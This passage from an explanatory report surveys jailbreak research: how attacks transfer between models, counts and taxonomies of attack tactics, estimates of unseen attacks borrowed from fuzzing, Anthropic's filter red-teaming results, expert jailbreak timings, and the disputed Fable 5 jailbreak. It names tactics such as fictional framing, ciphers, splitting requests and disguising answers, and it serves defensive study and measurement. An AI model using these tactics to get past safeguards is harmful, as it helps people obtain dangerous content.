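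GCG suffixes are ordinary input that an attacker can send to any model, but a suffix found with one model's gradients can be closely tailored to that model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* identifies three statistical properties that correlate strongly with whether a suffix transfers. One is a property of the harmful request without the suffix, so the same suffix may transfer with some requests and not others.

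For a developer collecting attacks, a persona jailbreak that worked on a competitor's model is probably worth testing, while a GCG string from another model is less likely to be useful. Obidov and colleagues found that training on 15 jailbreaks written by people protected slightly better than training on 15 GCG attacks, which is consistent with this. But an attack that works on many models isn't necessarily a good training example against other attacks, and these transfer studies did not test whether it is.

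### Removing the strongest jailbreaks

If jailbreaks exploit shared weaknesses, fixing the most common weaknesses should leave attackers with fewer alternatives. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, measured how well an attacker can do with the jailbreaks that still work. They tested 70 known jailbreaks on 15 open models with 270 million to 120 billion weights. Their simulated attacker, which has no special expertise, tries jailbreaks on practice requests and increasingly favors the ones that work. It then gets one attempt at each of 1,239 new harmful requests.

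With all 70 jailbreaks available, the best of the attacker versions that tried one jailbreak per practice request succeeded on about 85% of the new requests, even when it had practiced on other subjects. Shukla and colleagues then ranked the jailbreaks by their average success across the 15 models and removed the top 60. Several versions of the attacker still succeeded about half the time by choosing among the remaining ten, compared with about 20% for an attacker that picked from those ten at random.

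Another test varied how many of the 16 jailbreaks with average success rates of at least 60% the attacker could use. The attacker's success rate hardly changed, even with none of them available. Blocking the most common attacks first may therefore do little to stop someone who can look for alternatives, particularly if the common attacks are also the strongest. It would still help against people who try one famous jailbreak and give up.

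Alternatives remain partly because different jailbreaks work on different models. One jailbreak succeeded 73% of the time on average but only 6% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. An attacker who learned which jailbreaks suited that model succeeded 49% of the time. These differences also make the removal test harsher than a real developer's situation, because the ten jailbreaks with the lowest average success could include one that works well on a particular model. A developer would instead rank jailbreaks by their success on its own model.

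The figure of about 50% looks much less alarming given that the models complied with about 44% of the test requests when Shukla and colleagues used no jailbreak. Removing the top 60 jailbreaks therefore reduced the attacker's advantage over simply asking from about 41 percentage points to about 6. Individual models may differ greatly from these averages, and the remaining jailbreaks could still help an attacker a great deal against a model that refuses nearly all plain requests. Subtracting each model's compliance rate without a jailbreak, as Meade and colleagues did, would show more clearly how much the jailbreaks add.

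An attacker needs many attempts to learn which jailbreaks work, and a provider might notice and block them, but the attacker can practice on a different model. After practicing on the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, an attacker succeeded 87% of the time on the 27-billion version, only two percentage points less than after practicing on the larger model. Practice also carried over between some models from different companies. In a small test on Grok, a commercial system, an attacker that had practiced on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 21% of the time. Knowledge of which jailbreaks to try can therefore transfer between models even when individual GCG strings don't.

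Shukla and colleagues took jailbreaks away from the attacker but left the models unchanged, so their experiment doesn't show what retraining would do. Ball and colleagues' results suggest that training a model on the 60 strongest jailbreaks could also weaken the other ten. It might instead make some of the ten more effective, as happened with one attack family in the prompt-injection experiment that Damianakis and Psounis cite. A real attacker could also invent jailbreaks outside the original 70.

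Researchers could test this directly by retraining a model on the 60 strongest jailbreaks and letting the attacker practice again on the retrained version. They would measure how often the other ten succeed before and after retraining, and how the model responds to plain harmful requests and to harmless ones. If the ten became less effective only because the model refused more of everything, the retraining would not have corrected a weakness that the jailbreaks share.

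## Whether the kinds of attack can be counted

If most jailbreaks exploit a few shared weaknesses, a developer might be able to list every kind of attack and train the model against each one. Whether anyone could complete such a list depends on what counts as a kind of attack.

### Prompts, tactics and weaknesses

One pupil asks the homework helper, which should never swear, for a scene about an angry sailor, and another asks for a story about a furious pirate. These two prompts use one tactic, which is to present the request as fiction. A third pupil uses a different tactic and asks which words the school's chat filter should block. All three prompts might work because of a single weakness in the model, since its decision to answer may depend on the apparent purpose of a request and not on the words the answer will contain.

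Prompts are easy to count, but the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models and produced 8,648 successful attacks in 271,588 attempts. The organizers removed only exact duplicates, so an attack that differed from another by one comma counted as new.

To count tactics, someone has to decide which differences between attacks matter. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes that two prompt injections use the same technique, whatever their wording, if they match in how the injected text breaks out of its surroundings, what kind of authority it gains, what it is meant to do and how the result gets back to the attacker.

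Developers would most like to count the weaknesses inside a model, but nobody can list these directly. Researchers have to infer them by changing something in the model and seeing which attacks stop working. When Ball and colleagues subtracted the vector of one jailbreak, most of the others stopped working too, which suggests that the models they tested had far fewer weaknesses than there are tactics.

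### From 16,901 tactics to about 397

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested whether new jailbreaks mostly recombine old tactics. They collected 32 papers on attacks, published between November 2022 and November 2024. An automated pipeline extracted 16,901 tactics from harmful requests and their jailbreak versions. That is more than 500 per paper, so most must be repeats or close variants. The pipeline then compressed them into a dictionary of about 397 basic tactics, and language models wrote a readable description of each. One basic tactic, used in two separately published attacks, is to present a request as academic work.

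The dictionary contained only attacks from before August 15, 2024, and the researchers tested it on later ones. For each tactic in a later attack, the method finds the basic tactics that match it best and gives each a weight. On average, about five to seven basic tactics were enough. An explainability score measures how well the old tactics account for the new one. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* reports that this score rose as the researchers added more attacks to the dictionary, then leveled off at about 4.3 to 4.4. Dabas and colleagues interpret this as diminishing novelty.

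The plateau suggests that adding more old attacks would explain little more of new ones. But the curve would also level off if the dictionary missed a similar part of every new tactic, and that part might be what makes the new attack work.

The test also covers only about three and a half months, from the cutoff to the newest papers in November 2024. Researchers who publish that close together have read the same earlier papers and are often attacking the same models, so attacks from two years later would be a much harder test.

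Choosing five to seven tactics out of 397 also allows so many combinations that some might fit almost any text. A high score would be stronger evidence of recombination if the same dictionary scored poorly on text that isn't a jailbreak.

### Training on combinations of tactics

A more practical test is whether a model that has learned the basic tactics resists new attacks. Dabas and colleagues developed a form of adversarial training that uses the dictionary to generate examples. It rewrites a harmful request with several basic tactics at once, for example by asking for the answer as program code and adding an appeal to authority. The model trains on many combinations of tactics instead of a stored set of complete jailbreaks.

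Dabas and colleagues trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, and report that the training substantially improved resistance to unseen attacks, including ones spread over several messages, while over-refusal stayed low. On most attack families, a trained open model also did better than o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, at a similar rate of over-refusal.

They also varied the contents of the training data. Covering more of the basic tactics improved resistance to new attacks, and they conclude that this coverage matters, "not just data scale". Models trained on examples that combined only a few tactics resisted simple attacks, but they needed training on examples that combined more tactics to resist more elaborate ones.

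This is some of the most direct evidence that a larger corpus helps more when it adds missing tactics than when it adds versions of familiar ones. It fits the results from *CHASE* and from many-shot jailbreaking, where more varied training attacks also gave broader protection. It does not show how well the trained models would resist someone who adapts attacks to them, and many trained defences that stopped unseen attacks have failed against such attackers.

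### Eighty billion combinations

Even if the 397 basic tactics were a complete list, nobody could list the attacks that people can build from them. The number of ways to choose five is

397 × 396 × 395 × 394 × 393 / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 80 billion

With seven tactics, there are about 290 trillion combinations. These figures don't account for variation in the order of the tactics, the wording or the harmful request. Most of the combinations probably make no sense or don't work, but a developer can't tell which ones work without trying them.

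A much shorter list has the same problem. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization FAR.AI, used 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own. Another 21 are optional additions, such as a persona, and switching each on or off gives 2.1 million settings. Together, the 67 techniques give more than 100 million valid variants.

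The team tested 1,000 random variants on requests about weapons and cyberattacks, and counted a variant as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one subject area. None did on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But if 0.3% of the 100 million variants, or 300,000, were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that universal jailbreaks are rare among these variants on these models, but weak evidence that there are none.

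An attacker can also do better than random search. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random variants were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the 500 that an experienced red-teamer built from the same techniques. The expert mostly used a few techniques that tend to work. On the two models that had universal jailbreaks, the expert and random search largely did best in the same subject areas. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert was exploiting the same weak points more effectively, which again suggests that there are fewer weaknesses than attacks.

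A defender may be able to handle a large number of combinations without seeing an example of each. There are 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, and pupils learn to do all of them from a few dozen examples because they learn the steps. A model might similarly learn to recognize each tactic wherever it appears.

How many examples this takes depends on how the tactics interact. If a model only has to learn how each pair of tactics works together, it has 78,606 pairs to cover, and each combination of five tactics contains ten pairs. With 50,000 random combinations of five, any given pair has a 99.8% chance of appearing at least once. If the model has to learn groups of three, it has more than 10 million to cover, and the same 50,000 examples would include fewer than 5% of them. Dabas and colleagues found that elaborate attacks call for training on more elaborate combinations,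 which suggests that pairs may not be enough.

### How broad categories hide new attacks

Another count, from a much larger set of papers, shows how much the answer depends on the categories. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract every named attack from 932 papers published since 2023. It found 6,366 mentions. Merging different names for the same attack (GCG alone had 29) left 2,521 distinct attacks. The team sorted these into 507 types, and the types into a grid of 24 cells based on the attacker's goal and the layer of defence the attack gets around.

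The number of attacks is therefore 6,366, 2,521, 507 or 24, depending on what is counted. Of the 507 types, the researchers added 106 for attacks that seemed possible but did not appear in any of the papers, which leaves 401 with actual examples. This is close to Dabas and colleagues' 397, but the 401 are types of complete attack and of methods for finding attacks, while the 397 are ingredients. Both totals also depend on how finely the researchers divided the material.

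If the categories are broad enough, every new attack fits into an existing one. Sixty of the 507 types each contain ten or more different attacks. The type for altered images contains 126, including 40 that papers had presented as new. A developer who counted only types would have recorded none of those 40 as new, even though a defence against the earlier attacks might not stop them.

When categories are narrow, an attack can look new just because a different person labeled it. Two experts who independently labeled 115 attacks agreed on which of the 507 types an attack belonged to 70% of the time, and on which of the 24 cells 86% of the time.

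The papers' own claims of novelty don't show that attacks are running out. The table leaves out the first half of 2023, which had only three papers.

| Period | Papers | Attacks mentioned | Presented as new | Share new | New per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 42 | 253 | 68 | 26.9% | 1.6 |
| First half of 2024 | 74 | 528 | 101 | 19.1% | 1.4 |
| Second half of 2024 | 120 | 969 | 142 | 14.7% | 1.2 |
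| First half of 2025 | 183 | 1,397 | 235 | 16.8% | 1.3 |
| Second half of 2025 | 182 | 1,446 | 259 | 17.9% | 1.4 |
| Early 2026 | 259 | 1,752 | 357 | 20.4% | 1.4 |

The share of new attacks fell until late 2024 and then rose. The papers Dabas and colleagues studied end in November 2024, when the share was at its lowest, so a study that continued to 2026 might have found less of a plateau.

But a high or low share is weak evidence about whether the kinds of attack are running out. A typical paper presents one or two new attacks and compares them with several older ones, so the share depends heavily on how many older attacks it includes. The number of new attacks per paper hardly changed. Researchers also have a reason to call their attacks new, and Iyer and colleagues could correct such a claim only if another paper in the collection contradicted it.

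The data show that the range of attacks changes as products change. Attacks that try to make a model misuse its tools grew from 5% of distinct attacks in late 2023 to 16% in early 2026, as companies gave models more tools. A complete list of attacks on a 2023 chatbot would therefore have missed some attacks on a 2026 agent.

### Attacks that never appear in papers

Both studies count published attacks, and people who break models for reasons other than publication may use different ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) selected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed systems. Nineteen of the 28 use ciphers to disguise the request and the answer. In Iyer and colleagues' list, all forms of disguise, including meaningless suffixes, account for 132 of the 507 types. The comparison is rough, since one figure counts selected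 jailbreaks and the other counts types, but it suggests that some tactics may be much more common among skilled attackers than in the literature.

Researchers favor attacks that are easy to describe and to test on models they can run themselves. They can also publish a new idea more easily than a small change that happens to work. Criminals have no reason to publish a working attack, and red-teamers who report to a company may have to keep their methods secret.

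The collection is incomplete even for published work. Iyer and colleagues checked it against another survey, which cited 26 papers on relevant attacks, and only eight of those papers were in the collection. All the techniques in the other 18 were already on their list, because papers in the collection had mentioned them. This suggests that the list covers well-known techniques, but the check can't show what is missing from the literature as a whole.

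### Estimating what is missing

A developer can estimate how incomplete a collection is without knowing the full list. Suppose the developer has 1,000 successful attacks, has labeled each with its main tactic, and finds that 120 of them use a tactic that appears only once. Good-Turing estimation divides the second number by the first:

chance that the next success uses a new tactic ≈ 120 / 1,000 = 12%

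*Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) traces the method to Alan Turing's work on the Enigma code during the Second World War. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953. Turing had given him a simple justification for it, which Good later forgot.

To see why it works, we can check whether each attack's tactic appears among the other 999. For 120 of the attacks, it doesn't. If the attacks arrived in random order, the last one therefore had a 12% chance of using a tactic that the developer hadn't seen before, and the next one has almost the same chance.

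In symbols, if tactic *i* accounts for a share *pᵢ* of all successes, the expected value of the estimate after *n* successes is the sum over all tactics of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^(*n*−1). The true chance that the next success uses a new tactic is, on average, the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^*n*. Each term in the second sum is the matching term in the first multiplied by 1 − *pᵢ*, which is close to 1 for rare tactics, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. The estimate also has random error. If 60 tactics appear exactly twice in the collection, a standard approximation gives a range of about 9% to 15% for the true chance.

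The estimate is of how often new tactics will turn up, not how many there are. In the earlier example with 1,000 attack types used in proportion to 1/rank, a random sample of 1,000 attempts would miss about two thirds of the types, but only about 21% of further attempts would use them.

The method requires attacks to be drawn independently from the same distribution. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states this condition when it applies the estimate to rare facts. Attack collections often violate the condition. In the prompt-injection contest, participants averaged about 19 successes each. Someone who finds a tactic and uses it 19 times makes it look common, even if nobody else knows it. Counting how many different people used each tactic would reduce this problem.

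Removing duplicates also ruins the estimate. Google's staff check that each new attack on Gemini is not already in the catalogue, which makes sense for training. But if a catalogue lists every tactic only once, each appears to have been seen only once, and the estimated chance that the next attack will use a new tactic is 100%. The developer has to keep a separate record of how often each tactic turned up.

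The estimate depends on the choice of categories as much as before. If the developer labels the 1,000 attacks by their exact text, almost all are unique, so the estimate is close to 100%. If the developer uses 24 broad cells, probably none contains only one attack, so the estimate would be zero. Neither number measures how likely the retrained model is to fail.

### The same problem in software testing

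Software testers have used this kind of estimate for years. A fuzzer feeds large numbers of randomly altered inputs to another program to find ones that make it crash. If the fuzzer finds no crash in a day, the tester has to decide whether to keep running it. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats this as the problem of an ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species are still missing. Each input corresponds to an insect, and the path it takes through the program's code corresponds to the insect's species.

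In Böhme's main example, a fuzzer tested a widely used image library:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen exactly twice | 70 | 42 |
| Inputs needed to find another path | About 142,000 | About 1.3 million |
| Estimated share of all paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The fourth row is the number of inputs divided by the number of paths seen once, which is the inverse of the Good-Turing estimate. The last row estimates the number of missing paths with a related formula, *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₁ is the number of paths seen once and *f*₂ is the number seen twice. After 12 hours this gives 447²/140, or about 1,430 missing paths, in addition to the 4,944 already found. For the attack collection with 120 tactics seen once and 60 seen twice, the formula gives 120 missing tactics. Böhme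 recommends treating such totals as lower limits, because some species may exist only in places nobody has searched.

The same test shows how an estimate can mislead. Just before the sixth hour, the number of paths seemed to be leveling off at about 3,000. Then the fuzzer found many more, reaching 5,392 after a week. Explanation scores or the number of attack types could also level off and then rise again if someone discovers a new way to attack.

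Labeling is a problem in ecology too. Böhme cites a study in which experts judged whether two bumblebee pictures showed the same species and were right only 60% of the time.

Attacks that combine several tactics need to be counted differently. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe a hypothetical program in which a single run reaches a rarely used part of the code and passes through more than 1,000 new pieces at once. The number of pieces seen exactly once in 100 runs jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by the number of runs gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. For jailbreaks, a developer would likewise count the attacks that contain a tactic seen in no other attack, so a prompt with six new tactics would count only once.

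*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, July 2026) applied the same division to reports from people who test software before its release. A fuzzer's inputs may be nothing like what people do, so an estimate based on them may not apply to users. If each report records a problem that a real user ran into, the share of reports about defects seen only once estimates the chance that the next user meets an unknown defect.

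The estimate is an upper bound only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it averaged 29.3%, against a true value of 27.7%, but it was at or above the true value in only 53% of individual sets of reports. A developer who needs a safe limit has to add a margin for random variation. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also warn against using public defect archives, because they usually list a defect once, however many users encountered it, and mix reports from many versions of the software.

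### After a patch

The comparison with ordinary software fails because attackers respond to a fix by looking for other defects. Users of ordinary software are mostly trying to get something done, so they don't start looking for more defects when a developer fixes the ones they reported.

Suppose attackers achieve 1,000 successes a week, and the Good-Turing estimate for new tactics is 12%. The developer then trains the model so well that every tactic in the collection stops working, with no effect on any other. If attackers carry on exactly as before, only the 12% of successes that used unknown tactics remain. If some of the blocked attackers switch to a tactic that still works, and get as many successes with it as they used to, the result is very different:

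| Invented figures | Successes per week after the patch |
|---|---|
| Nobody switches | 120 |
| Half of the blocked attackers switch | 560 |
| All of them switch | 1,000 |

The estimate before the patch was the same in all three cases, 12%, because it came from attackers who had no reason to switch. Even if nobody switches, the share of successes that use a new tactic rises from 12% to 100% after the patch, because only those tactics still work.

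Attackers who learn can make the estimates less reliable even when the target isn't patched. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and make further changes to it, so their chance of finding a particular error grows over time. In 2018, Böhme found that the estimates still worked reasonably well for such a fuzzer once it had run long enough. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk for these fuzzers. A tester who relied on them might stop too early, even though reaching the intended level of safety would take a run orders of magnitude longer. The paper develops estimators that allow for this kind of learning, but in its setting only the fuzzer changes, whereas the developer of a language model keeps changing the target as well.

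A developer can get closer to the required conditions by starting a new collection after every patch and using an automated attacker that begins from the same state each time and doesn't learn during the test. The attacks are then independent draws from one distribution, and the estimates before and after the patch are comparable. But the estimates cover only attacks that this attacker can produce, a limit Böhme also notes for fuzzers and the inputs they can generate. If the attacker never writes in a cipher, for example, the developer can't use its samples to estimate how often ciphers work, however many are collected.

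## What deployed systems show

Deployed models face real attackers, who may use methods that no simulated attacker would try. But public reports can't show how often these attackers succeed, because people post their successes and rarely their failures. If ten jailbreaks of a new model appear online in its first week, attackers might have made a thousand attempts or a million, so the success rate could be 1% or 0.001%. A popular model also attracts more attempts, so it may have more public jailbreaks than its predecessor even if it is harder to break. The people who publish jailbreaks are unusually skilled, so their results are a poor guide to what an ordinary user could do.

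To calculate a success rate, a developer would need a record of all attempts, or a random sample of them. For each attempt, the record would have to include the model version, the type of attack, the attacker's effort and whether the answer was harmful. Companies have some of these data. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days, which lets it study jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. But monitoring software flags only the attacks it recognizes, and the most important successes may be among those it misses. Checking random conversations by hand would hardly help, because if one conversation in a million contains a successful attack, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of including one.

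The best available substitute is to invite people to attack a system and record every attempt, including the failures. Anthropic has done this with several versions of its input and output filters.

### Filters trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that depend less on collected attacks than most trained defences do. The team at Anthropic first wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what the filters should allow and block. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers for each category in the constitution. The team translated and paraphrased these and applied known jailbreak techniques to them. It also had a model write new attacks from descriptions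 of known techniques. Past attacks therefore still influenced the training data, but mainly as a list of techniques rather than a collection of successful prompts.

One filter reads the user's input, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. Attackers can disguise a request in countless ways, but the answer usually has to contain the harmful information to be useful. The output filter can look for that information without recognizing the attack that produced it.

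The filters are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which Sharma and colleagues define as methods that reliably get detailed harmful information on the vast majority of questions in a subject area. A jailbreak that worked on only one or two questions would be much less dangerous, because a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need correct answers to many questions and couldn't easily tell which answers were wrong.

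Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its guarded model and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody got more than six answers at a level of detail similar to an unguarded model's. One report seemed to succeed, but only because an ordinary software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had flagged the answer.

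This early version refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use. Anthropic then trained improved filters, which blocked over 95% of withheld jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model alone. The new filters increased refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The 3,000 hours of human testing were spent on the early version, so they can't show how well people would have done against the improved filters.

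### From 13 serious jailbreaks to one

Attackers later got past a similar pair of filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that worked. One splits a harmful request into pieces that look harmless separately. The other makes the model disguise its answer, sometimes so well that nobody could understand it without seeing the question. Both work because one filter reads the input and the other reads only the output.

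Anthropic replaced the pair of filters with a single filter that reads each answer together with the question. To save compute, it then added a small first filter that passes only suspicious conversations to a larger one. In the final version, the first filter is a probe that uses the model's activations.

The team tested each design by having people try to get answers to eight forbidden questions. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

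| Design | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Added compute (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

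Unlike public reports, these results include a count of attempts. They suggest that new attacks became less likely to succeed while the cost of the defence fell, but the number of successes is small. At the first design's success rate, the 198,000 attempts on the final design would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three later designs together give stronger evidence, because they had 8 serious jailbreaks, compared with about 19 expected at the first design's rate. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the filters protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests.

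The improvement came mainly from giving the filter more of the conversation, not from collecting more attacks. Anthropic trained the single filter on the same kind of machine-written data as the old pair, and an ordinary input filter did the new job well without special training. When Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe, they used about a quarter of the available data because adding more didn't improve it. A probe is a very simple classifier, though, and a larger filter might have learned more from the rest.

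Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design and found one serious jailbreak but no universal one. The person who found the serious jailbreak needed 30 hours, but that figure excludes the time spent by everyone who failed. Attackers who don't know whether they are as skilled as that person should expect to need far longer than 30 hours.

Stronger attackers may need less time. Experts outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

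### How long experts take

AISI, a government body that tests leading models, also measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the experts found one in every system they tested.

Two tests on biological misuse used leading models released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes because a publicly known attack still worked. The second took more than seven hours, and the expert had to develop a new attack. A developer who blocks known attacks would hope for an increase like this, roughly 40-fold, because attackers then have to invent new ones. AISI attributes such progress to several changes, including safety training, extra monitoring, and faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks. The comparison can't separate their effects, and two tests are too few to establish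 a trend.

The times also vary greatly between models and topics. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, put the range for recent models from different companies at about 30 minutes to five hours. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. As Davies pointed out, a model can look robust in its developer's tests while people quickly post examples of it writing something offensive, because the tests and the posts concern different requests.

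More capable models weren't consistently harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

Results from 2026 don't show a clear further increase in the time experts need to find jailbreaks. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests on GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before that model's launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected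 further testing to uncover similar ones.

These results concern cyberattacks, so they aren't directly comparable with the seven hours for biological misuse. The experts' tools have also improved, so if an attack takes them as long as before, the defence may have become stronger.

Another measure is the cost of finding a jailbreak with a fixed method. From its tests of random combinations of known techniques, FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each model. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gave these estimates:

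| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 |

Every weakness FAR.AI found was to a known kind of attack that other companies already had a defence against, so training or filtering against known attacks could still help the two weaker models a great deal. But attackers who fail on one model can try another, and one company's patches can't prevent this displacement between models.

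In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave explains that FAR.AI deliberately didn't make its test as hard as possible. The attacks didn't adapt to each refusal, which may be why GPT-5.6 Sol resisted them all, even though AISI's experts had broken pre-launch versions of GPT-5.6 in every round. OpenAI had also fixed the attacks reported by AISI by the time FAR.AI ran its test.

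### Figures from the developers

System cards, the documents that companies publish about new models, often include results from the company's own attacks on them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, so if each attempt had the same independent chance of getting past the model's refusals, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average instead of 2.4.

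That would be a useful improvement, but real attempts aren't equally likely to succeed, and an attacker would still have to get past OpenAI's separate filters. A single refusal rate also doesn't measure how often attackers succeed if they keep trying, and repeated attempts made a large difference in the Claude Opus 4.6 tests.

OpenAI tested Astra by replaying jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, to make sure they no longer worked, and by running new automated attacks with its latest attacking models. Replaying old jailbreaks mainly tests whether an update has undone an earlier fix.

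### The Fable 5 jailbreak

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, but the company said at the release that someone would probably find one eventually. Soon after, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny claimed to have bypassed the safeguards. Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had got past its strongest safeguards to produce truly dangerous content, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

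The US government was more concerned about a report from researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, the government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The 99% figure applies to a technique Anthropic had already seen, so it is evidence that the patch worked, but not that the filter would stop a new technique.

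Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor, because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. CNAS (2026), a think tank, described the severity as contested in late June. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, though outsiders could check its comparison with other models.

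Disputes like this are one reason why counting jailbreaks is a poor measure of risk. Anthropic has since proposed a scale from 0 to 4, on which each level is several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on four things:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do with other tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works on
- how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an actual attack
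- how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique

In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then if no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score zero, because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell.

A jailbreak can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, using two attacks that break up requests and disguise answers. Its accuracy dropped from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Both could be counted as successful jailbreaks, even though the attacker would get many wrong answers.

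### Why the speed of repair matters

The harm from a jailbreak also depends on how long it keeps working, so faster repair can make a model much safer even if attackers find new jailbreaks more often. Suppose attackers always need 30 days to find a new jailbreak after the last one stops working. If each repair takes 30 days, they find about six jailbreaks a year and the model is open to attack half the time. If each repair takes one day, they find about twelve a year, but the model is open to attack only 3% of the time.

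Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work this idea into a model of risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In their example, the people who might misuse the system are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The expected damage per year is

*a* · *D* · ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

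Here *a* is the number of attempts to cause harm each year, *D* is the average damage from a successful attempt, *f*(*t*) describes how much time the people making these attempts are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds. Comparing the result with and without the AI system gives the risk the system adds.

Safeguards reduce this risk by making people spend more time for the same chance of success:

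*p*_with safeguards(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_without safeguards(*r*/*Q*)

Without safeguards, someone who makes *Q* useful requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests. Safeguards add *E*(*r*), the time that person spends getting around them. To estimate *E*(*r*), the developer pays skilled people to attack the system and records how many harmful requests they complete over time.

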